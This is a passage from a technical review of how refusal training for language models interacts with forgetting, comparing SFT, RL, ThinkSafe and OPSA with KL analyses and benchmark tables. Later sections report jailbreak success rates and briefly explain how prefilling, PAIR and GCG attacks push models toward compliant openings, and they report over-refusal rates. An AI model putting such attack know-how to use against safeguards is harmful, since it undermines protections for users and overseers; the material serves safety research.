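These figures are reverse KL. The forward KL is infinite in every row, because the model has completely stopped giving a response that it used to give 70% of the time. Suppose instead that training leaves a total probability of 0.01 on compliance and rambling, in their old proportions. A model that keeps its own mix of refusals then has a forward KL of 3.13 nats, and one that puts 0.98 on the teacher's wording and 0.01 on its own has 4.01. The gap shrinks to 0.88 nats because most of the forward KL now comes from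 giving up compliance, which any successful refusal training has to do. **On-policy sampling can save the distance that comes from wording, but not the distance that comes from refusing.**

### From one round to a whole training run

Shenfeld and colleagues extend the result by treating RL as two alternating steps. Filtering finds q<sub>t</sub>, the always-rewarded distribution closest to the current model π<sub>t</sub>. Training then finds the model closest to q<sub>t</sub>:

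$$q_t = \arg\min_{q \in P^*} D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_t), \qquad \pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} D_{\text{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, \pi)$$

Here P<sup>*</sup> is the set of distributions that always earn the reward, and Π is the set of distributions that the model can represent. Their theorem states that, under certain conditions, repeating these steps leads to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

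which is the always-rewarded model closest to the starting model π<sub>0</sub>. The loss contains no KL penalty, so the closeness comes entirely from where the samples come from.

The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, a reward of 0 or 1 and a convex family of policies. The full proof is stricter and requires an exponential family (roughly, one in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters) that gives every response some probability. It also requires that some policy in the family always earns the reward, and that the fitting errors, summed over all training steps, are finite.

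Two of these conditions conflict if taken literally. A model that gives every response some probability will occasionally give a bad one, so it cannot always earn the reward. The result can therefore hold only as a limit that training approaches. Shenfeld and colleagues also note that neural networks do not generally form a family of the required kind, and they offer the theorem to explain a tendency.

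Real training also takes one small gradient step per batch instead of fitting the model fully to the filtered samples, and this can change the endpoint. Suppose the toy model is a table of four adjustable scores that determine the four probabilities. On average, a gradient step raises each refusal's score in proportion to its current probability, so the ratio of the model's own wording to the teacher's climbs above 20 to 1. In the limit, the model refuses only in its own words. It has then moved 1.61 nats instead of the minimum 1.56, which is still far less than 4.61. This still supports the weaker claim that RL ends up near the closest solution because it strengthens good responses that the model already gives. The model also loses variety, as Kirk and colleagues found in practice.

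Rare behaviours are still hard to learn. If a model refuses a certain kind of request only once in a million samples, a version that always refuses it must have a KL divergence of at least 13.8 nats from the original model on those requests, and RL will probably never sample a refusal to reinforce.

### Forgetting with and without negative gradients

To test the idea on language models, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions (which they call Science Q&A) and tool use. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For RL, they used GRPO with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty. For SFT, they used the same prompts, with responses from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry.

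A model can forget less simply by learning less, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best performance on old tasks at each level of accuracy on the new task. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old benchmarks barely changed with RL but fell with SFT, most steeply after training on mathematics.

They then ran four methods on Science Q&A, which cover every combination of on-policy sampling and negative gradients:

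| | On-policy samples | Fixed responses from other models |
|---|---|---|
| **Negative gradient** | GRPO | SimPO |
| **No negative gradient** | REINFORCE, 0/1 reward | SFT |

SimPO is similar to DPO but has no reference model. It was trained on correct responses from the SFT data and incorrect ones from another model. REINFORCE gave much the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as GRPO, while SimPO behaved like SFT. REINFORCE and GRPO, the two on-policy methods, also reached the same accuracy as SimPO and SFT with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model.

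This is the most direct test of on-policy sampling against negative gradients, and it clearly favours on-policy sampling, but it covers only one task and one small model. Removing the negative gradient from on-policy training is also a mild change, as the first section explained, so the similarity between REINFORCE and GRPO is not very surprising. SimPO's failure to reduce forgetting is more informative, but SimPO lowered the probability of another model's mistakes, which Qwen may never have been likely to make.

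In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with four Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: IFEval (following instructions), MMLU (general knowledge) or Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target). SFT used correct responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each cell gives the rise in accuracy on the trained task (the gain), then the average fall in accuracy on the others (the drop), both in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

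| Model | Trained on | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

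The paper's version of REINFORCE uses the 0/1 reward without a baseline, so it has no negative gradient. In the most useful comparison, which trained Qwen on Countdown, REINFORCE gained 11.9 points and lost nothing on other tasks, while SFT gained 10.4 and lost 29.2. Both learned about the same amount, so REINFORCE did not avoid the losses by learning less.

In other cells, REINFORCE might have forgotten little partly because it learned little. On Countdown, REINFORCE improved Llama by 7.5 points and GRPO improved it by 60.4, so it is less impressive that the REINFORCE model forgot nothing. The IFEval results weakly suggest that the negative gradient helps, because REINFORCE forgot more than GRPO on both models even though it learned less. But GRPO also rescales its updates, so the negative gradient may not be the cause.

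### Forgetting without the KL penalty

Chen and colleagues tested the KL penalty by running GRPO with β = 0.05 and β = 0. The trade-off between gain and drop was similar at both settings, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval.

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on seven visual question-answering tasks in sequence, using GRPO. At the end, the model averaged 60.0% across the seven tasks with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01) and 59.5% without one. But without the penalty, training became unstable during the last three tasks, and the team had to restart from earlier checkpoints several times.

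The unpenalised model also did badly on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in an image, but only when it reasoned before answering. It then scored 74.2, compared with 88.5 for the penalised model and 86.6 for the starting model. When all three answered directly, it scored highest, at 87.6. The penalty can therefore protect some behaviour that the learned tasks don't test, even though it is not the main reason that a model trained with RL retains those tasks.

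### How fresh the samples need to be

In Shenfeld and colleagues' four-way comparison, the on-policy methods differed from the others in two ways. They trained on the model's own responses rather than outside ones, and they kept generating new responses rather than using a fixed set. Chen and colleagues separated these two differences with a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning they call Self-SFT. The starting model wrote five responses to each prompt and was then trained with SFT for two epochs on the correct ones.

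Self-SFT caused a lot of forgetting, so training on the model's own responses is not enough to keep forgetting low. The table shows how many percentage points the two smaller models dropped on other tasks, with the forward KL from the starting model in brackets.

| Model | Method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | SFT | 26.2 (61.1) | 28.9 (48.4) | 24.2 (1,254.7) |
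| | Self-SFT | 6.9 (52.4) | 34.6 (39.3) | 25.3 (796.7) |
| | GRPO | 1.6 (2.6) | 0.3 (4.1) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | SFT | 6.2 (47.8) | 11.9 (9.2) | 29.5 (846.6) |
| | Self-SFT | 3.0 (25.0) | 14.0 (3.0) | 19.5 (896.1) |
| | GRPO | 0.6 (1.5) | 0.5 (0.4) | 0.9 (34.9) |

Self-SFT caused less forgetting than SFT on IFEval, but more on MMLU for both models. Its KL divergence was far larger than GRPO's in every column.

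In the filtering result, the closest possible target is the whole distribution of the model's own good responses. Self-SFT trains on at most five samples from that distribution per prompt, so it can move the model further without contradicting the result. Any particular long response is extremely unlikely, even for the model that wrote it. Training repeatedly on the same few texts pushes the model towards those exact texts and away from the many other good responses it could have given. In RL, each response affects only an update or so before a new one replaces it. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the large KL figures.

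The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also affects forgetting. In tests of Self-SFT, cutting it from 10<sup>−4</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> reduced forgetting, but the model was then less accurate on the new task, even after ten epochs instead of two.

Regenerating the responses occasionally was enough to prevent most of the forgetting. In Iterative-SFT, the current model writes a new set of responses at the start of each epoch. When Chen and colleagues tried this with Qwen 1.5B and 7B on IFEval and MMLU, it matched or beat SFT's accuracy on the new task, with little or no forgetting. Self-SFT and Iterative-SFT both train on the model's own correct responses, without a negative gradient or a KL penalty, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of using recently generated responses. The result also suggests an alternative to RL that takes less computing power and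 coordination, since it generates responses once per epoch instead of at every step.

Training can limit forgetting without fresh samples, however. Chen and colleagues saved the responses a model generated during a GRPO run and later used them for ordinary SFT. The resulting model learned slightly less than the GRPO model and forgot only slightly more.

Shenfeld and colleagues got an even stronger result in an artificial task. They trained a small network to recognise items of clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could be perfectly accurate in many ways. For a picture of a 4, it could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. In one version of SFT, the label was 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. The network learned these labels but forgot more about clothing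 than it did with RL.

They then calculated which correct labels would require the least change from the starting network and ran SFT on those. This "oracle" version forgot even less than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL. In this task, forgetting depended on how far the training target was from the starting network, and on-policy sampling was one way to find a nearby target. The oracle calculation was feasible only because the task had ten possible answers, so on-policy sampling may be the most practical way for a language model.

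### Whether KL divergence predicts forgetting

If forgetting depends on distance from the starting network, that distance should predict forgetting whatever the training method. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it did in the digit task. Across hundreds of runs, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against the forward KL from the starting network, measured on the new task. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Two sets of SFT labels led to different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but the results for both lay on the same curve.

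Reverse KL did nearly as well, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of how much the network's weights had changed did much worse, at 0.58 or below. The team also examined an earlier claim that RL changes only a small share of a model's weights. They traced this apparent sparsity to the low-precision number format used in training, which rounds very small updates away. With a more precise format, the models performed identically and the updates were no longer sparse.

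The fit was looser for the language models, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They call the relationship an empirical forgetting law. If it holds, a developer could estimate how much a model has forgotten without knowing which old abilities to test.

They also compared how the models internally represent random Wikipedia paragraphs, which were unrelated to the training tasks. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change from the starting model, an RL model scored 0.94, and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56.

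Chen and colleagues dispute the law. Across the 18 combinations in the previous table, the correlation between KL and forgetting is only 0.52 (R² of about 0.27). In some cases, the model that moved further from its starting point forgot less, as Llama's SFT model did compared with its Self-SFT model after training on MMLU. Qwen's Self-SFT model moved only 3.0 nats on MMLU and lost 14.0 points, whereas Llama's GRPO model moved 4.1 nats and lost 0.3.

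Much of this disagreement seems to come from pooling the three tasks. KL reaches 1,255 nats on Countdown and only 48 on MMLU, although the drops are similar in size. KL is summed over a response's tokens, so tasks with longer responses tend to have larger values. The correlation rises to 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown when calculated separately for each task. Each of these correlations is based on only six models, and GRPO's low values on both measures account for much of the pattern.

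The law therefore looks reasonable within a single task, but the same KL can go with very different amounts of forgetting on different tasks, and perhaps in different models. A developer could use KL to compare two training runs on the same data, but a fixed limit for every kind of training, such as 10 nats, would make little sense.

The law and the theorem also use different KL divergences. According to the theorem, RL finds the solution with the smallest reverse KL, but the law uses forward KL as the best predictor of forgetting. The difference hardly matters in the digit task, where the two predicted forgetting about equally well. It matters more for refusal training because, as the toy case showed, forward KL there mostly reflects the compliance that training has to remove.

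### Why a mode-seeking method can preserve old abilities

Chen and colleagues used a simple simulation to explain why RL with a KL penalty doesn't cause more forgetting than SFT. We might expect it to, because it minimises a reverse KL, which is mode-seeking and so might make the model abandon old abilities.

They represented the target as a distribution with two peaks, an old one for existing knowledge and a new one for the new task. In the first version, the model could form only one peak, which started on the old one, so both methods had to move it towards the new one. By the time the model's overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, SFT (forward KL) had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak and RL (reverse KL) had lost 0.70. SFT forgot slightly less, which matches the usual intuition.

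In the second version, the model had two peaks, one near the target's old peak and one some way from its new peak. RL moved the second peak to the new task and left the first almost unchanged. SFT first stretched the second peak and then took probability from the first to cover the target, which lost 0.12 of the old overlap. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is much more like this second version, because it already has many separate behaviours.

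The simulation is useful for intuition, but it does not match the experiments very closely. It depends on the equivalence between RL and reverse KL, which requires a KL penalty, and GRPO caused little forgetting even without one. Filtering explains those results more directly. The simulation also treats old and new abilities as competing peaks in one distribution, whereas in practice they are usually responses to different prompts.

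When Chen and colleagues moved the new peak in the simulation further from the model's nearest one, RL also began to cause forgetting. The same could happen if a model has no behaviour resembling the refusal that a developer wants to teach.

On-policy sampling can also fail when something else determines the training target. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) reports that on-policy self-distillation made models specialise faster but did not prevent forgetting, and could collapse on unfamiliar inputs. Sampling from the model may not keep it close to its starting point if the teacher's preferences are far from the model's.

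### Reward variance as another explanation

Lai and colleagues agree that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but they give a different reason. They measured how far a model's accuracy on each task had fallen from its best by the end of the training sequence. The average drop was 10.4 points for SFT, 2.3 for GRPO, 2.1 for RLOO and 3.8 for ReMax. RLOO and ReMax are RL methods that subtract a baseline from the reward, as GRPO does, but don't divide by the standard deviation.

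The other two groups describe the proposed reason differently. Shenfeld and colleagues take it to be learning from negative examples, and Chen and colleagues take it to be a particular way of estimating the advantage. Lai and colleagues themselves credit the variance of the reward. They define the forgetting risk of an update g, written R(g), as the size of the update, with more weight on parameters to which the old tasks are sensitive. Their argument is that, on average,

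$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(g_{\text{RL}})\right] \approx \operatorname{Var}[r] \cdot R(g_{\text{SFT}})$$

where r is the reward. If the model succeeds with probability s and the reward is 0 or 1, the variance is s(1 − s), which is never more than 1/4. In the toy case it is 0.21 × 0.79, or about 0.17, so an RL update would carry about a sixth of the risk of an SFT update. On a prompt where the model always succeeds or always fails, the variance is zero and there is no update.

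Of the two descriptions, Chen and colleagues' is closer to the formula, in which the variance enters through subtracting the average reward and negative examples get no special treatment.

Lai and colleagues present the argument as an intuition, not a strict bound, and it has several weaknesses. They say that high variance dampens an update and low variance allows a more aggressive one, but their formula implies the opposite. The argument also doesn't fit GRPO, the method they studied most closely, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the variance. In the toy batch from the first section, two advantages were 2 and eight were −0.5, so the average squared advantage was 1. This average is always 1 unless every response to a prompt earns the same reward. The only part of the effect that remains in GRPO is that prompts whose responses all earn the same reward produce no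 update.

Another problem is that the derivation assumes that the model's own responses disturb old tasks about as much, on average, as the reference answer does. This assumption rules out the effect that the other two groups consider most important, so the formula can't be used to test whether on-policy sampling matters.

The experiments are also evidence against reward variance as the main cause. REINFORCE with 0/1 reward doesn't subtract the average reward, but it still caused little forgetting in most cases. Skipping prompts that the model cannot solve is not enough to prevent forgetting either. Self-SFT skipped every prompt where all five samples were incorrect, and it still caused a lot of forgetting. When Lai and colleagues removed prompts on which the model never earned a sufficient reward, they kept only about half of the data, and GRPO's average forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points.

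Some of the difference between SFT and RL in their experiment may come from the learning rates and from how much each model learned. SFT's learning rate was ten times as high as RL's, and RL learned some tasks much less well. On PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images, the SFT model finished at 62.2% and the GRPO model at 41.3%. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-VL models trained to solve jigsaw puzzles. SFT learned quickly and forgot a lot, while RL learned slowly and retained more. Comparisons that match the amount of learning, such as Shenfeld and colleagues', are therefore more convincing.

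### What the forgetting experiments leave open about jailbreaks

Neither Shenfeld and colleagues nor Lai and colleagues tested refusals. Chen and colleagues included two safety benchmarks, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, among the tasks they used to measure forgetting, because fine-tuning often erodes safety. But they report only the average across all the tasks they did not train on.

That average drop can be small even when safety falls substantially, because it weights five tasks equally. A fall of 10 points on both safety benchmarks would add only 4 points to it. For Llama 8B trained on IFEval, GRPO's average drop of 3.4 points would be consistent with a loss of about 8 points on each safety benchmark and no change elsewhere. In most of the other GRPO runs, the average drop was close to zero, so a large loss of safety would have required large improvements on other tasks. This makes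 such a loss unlikely, but the evidence is indirect.

Even separate figures would show only whether refusals survive training on another task. To test whether on-policy sampling helps new refusals extend to unfamiliar jailbreaks, researchers need to train models to refuse and vary only the source of the responses.

We can't use the forgetting results to predict how that would turn out. If a jailbreak already works on the starting model, robustness depends on whether learning to refuse the training prompts also changes the model's response to that jailbreak. We can't infer this from a small KL divergence on the training prompts.

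## Refusal training on fixed and on freshly sampled responses

Developers can train a model to refuse using example refusals from three sources. An outside teacher can write them, the model can generate them once before training begins, or the model can keep generating new ones as it changes during training, which is on-policy sampling. If on-policy sampling is what makes refusals robust, then replacing the model's fixed responses with fresh samples should help, beyond any gain from replacing the teacher's responses with the model's own.

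Most of the experiments below measure harmlessness. Many also report reasoning scores, which measure forgetting. A study with a teacher called SafeLM tests whether later training on mathematics makes a model forget its refusals.

### Exposure bias

A model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, so the SFT loss on one example is a sum over tokens:

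$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here y<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the part of the response before token t. In SFT, that part always comes from the example, so if every example is a clean refusal, the model is only trained to continue clean refusals. In use, it continues its own text, which may begin badly. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes training on the model's own samples as a way to reduce this bias.

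Ordinary benchmarks can miss this problem. Suppose, for illustration, a trained model opens with compliant words on 2% of harmful prompts and then gives a harmful answer in 95% of those cases. An ordinary benchmark would report an attack success rate of 1.9%. A prefilling attack supplies the compliant opening, so it would succeed 95% of the time. If the model learned to recover from nine in ten compliant openings, the ordinary rate would fall only from 1.9% to 0.2%, but the prefilling rate would fall from 95% to 10%.

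On-policy sampling gives the model practice at recovering from bad openings, but less as training succeeds. The toy model from the first section complies 70% of the time, so about that share of its samples begin badly. Once training has reduced the share to 2%, the model gets little practice. RL can also reinforce a recovery only if the model produces one, whereas in on-policy distillation the teacher can correct the tokens after a bad opening even if the model never recovers by itself.

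### Refusals from a teacher and from the model itself

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) replace the outside teacher with the model's own refusals. They start with a reasoning model that often complies with harmful requests. They add a short instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The model writes its reasoning and answer, and a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, discards anything unsafe. The model responds to harmless prompts without an added instruction, and the same classifier filters those responses.

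Lee and colleagues then remove the instruction and run SFT on the accepted responses, so that the model learns to refuse without being told to. A frozen copy of the starting model writes all the responses before training, so the data is self-generated but fixed.

The filtering result from the previous section is a reason to keep the model's acceptable responses in their original proportions, but the refusal instruction can change those proportions. In the toy case, an instruction that tripled the probability of both the model's own refusal (from 0.20 to 0.60) and the teacher's wording (from 0.01 to 0.03) would keep the ratio at 20 to 1 and add no KL divergence. An instruction that raised one by a larger factor than the other would add some. Lee and colleagues show that the extra KL divergence is at most the average of log(1 + V), where V is the variance of this factor across acceptable refusals,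 divided by the square of its mean.

They compared ThinkSafe with SFT on SafeChain and STAR-1, whose responses come from outside teachers. The table gives their safety average (lower is better), the mean of the harmful-response rates on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak and the over-refusal rate on XSTest.

| Model | Before training | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
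| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 | 45.3 | 41.9 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3 | 37.6 | 25.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 | 31.6 | 20.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 | 29.4 | 15.4 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek distil 1.5B | 50.2 | 45.8 | 47.7 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek distil 7B | 43.7 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek distil 8B | 39.1 | 33.7 | 13.6 | 19.1 |

ThinkSafe did best on six of the seven models, and STAR-1 beat it on the largest DeepSeek model. ThinkSafe used SafeChain's prompts but trained each model on its own responses instead of a teacher's. The difference between those two columns may also reflect the quality of SafeChain's responses. Training on them made three of the Qwen models worse than they were before, which suggests that many of the responses are poor examples of refusal.

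The instruction to refuse seems to matter more than the source of the response. When Lee and colleagues left it out and filtered Qwen3-8B's ordinary responses instead, the safety average was 21.3, slightly worse than before training. That version kept a prompt only if all five sampled responses were safe, which favours prompts the model already usually answers safely. If a model responds safely to a prompt 30% of the time, all five responses will be safe only about 0.2% of the time, so the hardest prompts almost never enter the training data.

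Swapping data between two models is a better test of whether it matters which model wrote the responses, because both models had the refusal instruction when writing. Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5B DeepSeek model each wrote a dataset, and each then trained on the other's. The DeepSeek model's safety average, where lower is safer, fell by 14.3 points after training on Qwen's data and by 8.0 after training on its own. Qwen3-1.7B was safer to begin with, so its refusals may simply have been better.

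The exchange did harm both models' reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning average fell by 22.6 points after it trained on DeepSeek's data. This fits the forgetting experiments in the previous section and suggests that self-generated data mainly helps the model keep its other abilities.

### Self-generated responses to harmless prompts

The source of the harmless examples also affects over-refusal. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. They used a version of ThinkSafe's recipe in which they retried prompts that did not produce a refusal the first time. This reduced the share of prompts without a usable refusal from about 20% to 0.2%.

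Training on these refusals alone lowered the rate of unsafe responses on three general benchmarks from 26.3% to 0.1%, but raised over-refusal on XSTest from 2% to 74%. The model had written nearly every refusal itself, so self-generated data does not prevent over-refusal.

Adding harmless examples reduced over-refusal, especially when Qwen3-8B had written the responses. In a separate comparison that used single-attempt refusals, replacing SafeChain's responses to harmless prompts with the model's own responses to almost the same prompts cut over-refusal from 15.2% to 5.2%, but modestly raised the rate of unsafe responses. With another version of the refusal data, the same change cut over-refusal from 25.2% to 4.4%.

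On harmless examples, López-Ávila and colleagues penalised the forward KL from the starting model at each token instead of training the model to copy the text. The target was therefore always the model's original behaviour, and the text only determined where the trained model was compared with it. Holding the model to that behaviour apparently works better on text that the model would actually write, which is much like exposure bias, but on harmless examples.

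However, a classifier had checked that the model's own responses were answers, while SafeChain's responses had no such check. The source and the checking changed together, so either could explain the drop. All the responses were also fixed before training, so the result supports using self-generated data but doesn't show whether fresh sampling helps.

### Fixed and fresh samples compared

Lee and colleagues also compared ThinkSafe with two on-policy methods on Qwen3-0.6B. One was GRPO with a KL penalty and a reward from a safety classifier. The other was on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher was the starting model with ThinkSafe's refusal instruction added to harmful prompts. They also tried a version of ThinkSafe that replaces the SFT loss on harmless prompts with the forward KL from the starting model.

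| Method | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning average | Hours, including data generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 45.0 | – |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.65 | 44.0 | 3.05 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL term | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |

GRPO had on-policy sampling, a negative gradient and KL regularization, but it still ranked last of the four methods on safety. A likely reason is that the other three used the refusal instruction to make refusals common, while GRPO could reinforce only the refusals that the model gave without it.

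ThinkSafe and self-distillation used the same instruction, and their safety averages differ by only 0.75 points, which could easily be noise. Self-distillation took about twelve times as long. Its reasoning score was 1.7 points higher, but adding the KL term to ThinkSafe closed nearly all of that gap without fresh samples. These results are for one very small model.

*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a different ranking on three larger models. Each cell gives the harmful response rate averaged over four benchmarks, then the over-refusal rate averaged over two, both in percent.

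| Model | ThinkSafe | On-policy self-distillation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.5 / 2.6 | 16.5 / 6.8 | 16.3 / 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.0 / 2.8 | 5.8 / 4.0 | 4.9 / 7.4 |
| DeepSeek distil 7B | 29.6 / 4.2 | 24.4 / 5.4 | 14.6 / 8.2 |

Here both on-policy methods gave fewer harmful responses than ThinkSafe on every model, but they also refused more harmless requests, so part of their advantage may come from refusing more often in general. The training budgets also differed. ThinkSafe used its official settings, while self-distillation ran for 200 short steps on a smaller set of prompts. GRPO also had a second reward, from GPT-4o, for its responses to harmless prompts. These differences make it hard to judge how much fresh sampling helped, but the benefit looks modest.

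### OPSA and early tokens

Fu and colleagues make the strongest case for on-policy sampling in refusal training. Their method, OPSA, is a form of on-policy self-distillation in which the teacher has an extra instruction, c. In its basic form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

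The text y<sub>&lt;t</sub> now comes from the current model, so if the model has begun to comply, the training target is what the teacher would write next from that point. The context c is a strict instruction to refuse for harmful prompts and an instruction to answer helpfully for harmless ones. The main experiments use the average of this forward KL and the corresponding reverse KL.

To see which tokens the teacher's corrections affect most, Fu and colleagues compared the model's probabilities with the teacher's at each token of 500 responses that Qwen3-0.6B had given to harmful prompts before training. The difference was largest in the first 10 tokens and had faded by about the 30th. It was also large on words that typically open a compliant answer, such as "Sure", and on formatting such as a title. They argue that SFT trains evenly on all the tokens of a long response, although the first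 few words determine whether the model refuses.

After training, OPSA's model was closer to the teacher at these early tokens than ThinkSafe's was. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because OPSA trains the model to match that teacher. Where the corrections occur is more informative, because it depends only on the starting model and the instruction.

Fu and colleagues then compared ThinkSafe and OPSA on five models, using the same source of prompts and training all parameters in both cases. The harmful-response rate is an average over HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. The over-refusal rate is an average over XSTest and the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak. The safety score is 100 minus the average of all five rates, so higher is better.

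| Model | Harmful responses: ThinkSafe | Harmful responses: OPSA | Over-refusal: ThinkSafe | Over-refusal: OPSA | Gain in safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0 | 15.4 | 14.8 | 6.4 | +5.49 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 6.2 | +0.30 |
| DeepSeek distil 1.5B | 42.0 | 32.3 | 13.9 | 6.3 | +8.85 |
| DeepSeek distil 8B | 10.0 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 4.1 | +2.32 |

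The mean gain was 4.00 points, and reasoning also improved by 3.04 points on average. The gains were largest on the two models that ThinkSafe left least safe. Qwen3-8B had almost no room to improve, and OPSA's model gave slightly more harmful responses there. With a tenth of the prompts, OPSA was still 8.3 points ahead on Qwen3-0.6B and 5.5 points ahead on the smaller DeepSeek model.

### OPSA against jailbreaks

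Fu and colleagues also tested four kinds of jailbreak on 159 HarmBench behaviours. The table shows the average attack success rate, in percent, for two of the four kinds.

| Model | Prefilling: before training | Prefilling: ThinkSafe | Prefilling: OPSA | PAIR: before training | PAIR: ThinkSafe | PAIR: OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 49.5 | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 41.3 | 22.0 | 17.2 |
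| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 29.8 | 8.6 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek distil 1.5B | 53.2 | 14.3 | 3.6 | 48.8 | 34.8 | 25.8 |
| DeepSeek distil 8B | 26.6 | 8.2 | 0.4 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 20.5 |

OPSA resisted prefilling better than ThinkSafe on all five models, as we would expect if its main benefit is practice at recovering from bad openings. Against PAIR's rewritten requests, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models. Averaged over the models, PAIR succeeded 21.8% of the time against ThinkSafe and 22.0% against OPSA.

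ThinkSafe and OPSA differed little against the other two attacks. Jailbreak templates written by people succeeded 14.5% of the time on average against ThinkSafe and 15.1% against OPSA. Prompts that try to persuade the model succeeded 6.0% and 5.3% of the time. The clear advantage in robustness is therefore limited to prefilling.

An attacker who can keep trying often succeeds even when the average success rate is low. On four of the five OPSA models, at least one human-written template worked for each of 96% or more of the behaviours. On Qwen3-8B, OPSA reduced that share from 90.6% to 61.6%, although the average success rate per attempt fell only from 1.4% to 0.7%.

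Liu and colleagues tested OPSA on another model, Qwen3-4B, with 100 harmful prompts. PAIR succeeded 2% of the time against OPSA and 5% against ThinkSafe. GCG succeeded 37% of the time against OPSA, 12% against ThinkSafe and 21% against the model before training. The GCG result fits poorly with the early-token explanation, because this version of GCG searches for characters that push the model towards a compliant opening. OPSA may teach a model to recover from such an opening without making the opening harder to trigger.

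### What OPSA changed besides the sampling

Fu and colleagues present their comparison of OPSA with ThinkSafe as a test of on-policy training, but the two methods differ in three ways. OPSA uses fresh samples. It also matches the teacher's whole probability distribution at every token, whereas ThinkSafe raises the probability of a single written response. Finally, the two methods give the teacher different instructions.

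On harmless prompts, OPSA's teacher is instructed to be helpful, while ThinkSafe uses no instruction. For harmful prompts, Fu and colleagues chose OPSA's instruction from 30 candidates by picking the one with the highest teacher flip rate, which is the share of the starting model's unsafe responses that became safe. They describe their ThinkSafe runs as a faithful reproduction, which suggests that those runs kept the original, milder wording. They also measured flip rates on HarmBench, which they later used as a test, so OPSA may have had a small advantage there.

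Their own experiments show how much the instruction matters. They trained three models with OPSA on small datasets, changing only the refusal instruction and the number of harmless prompts:

| Model | Flip rate, weakest instruction | Flip rate, strongest instruction | Safety score, weakest | Safety score, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.0% | 77.5% | 64.2 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.0% | 66.3% | 78.6 | 88.4 |
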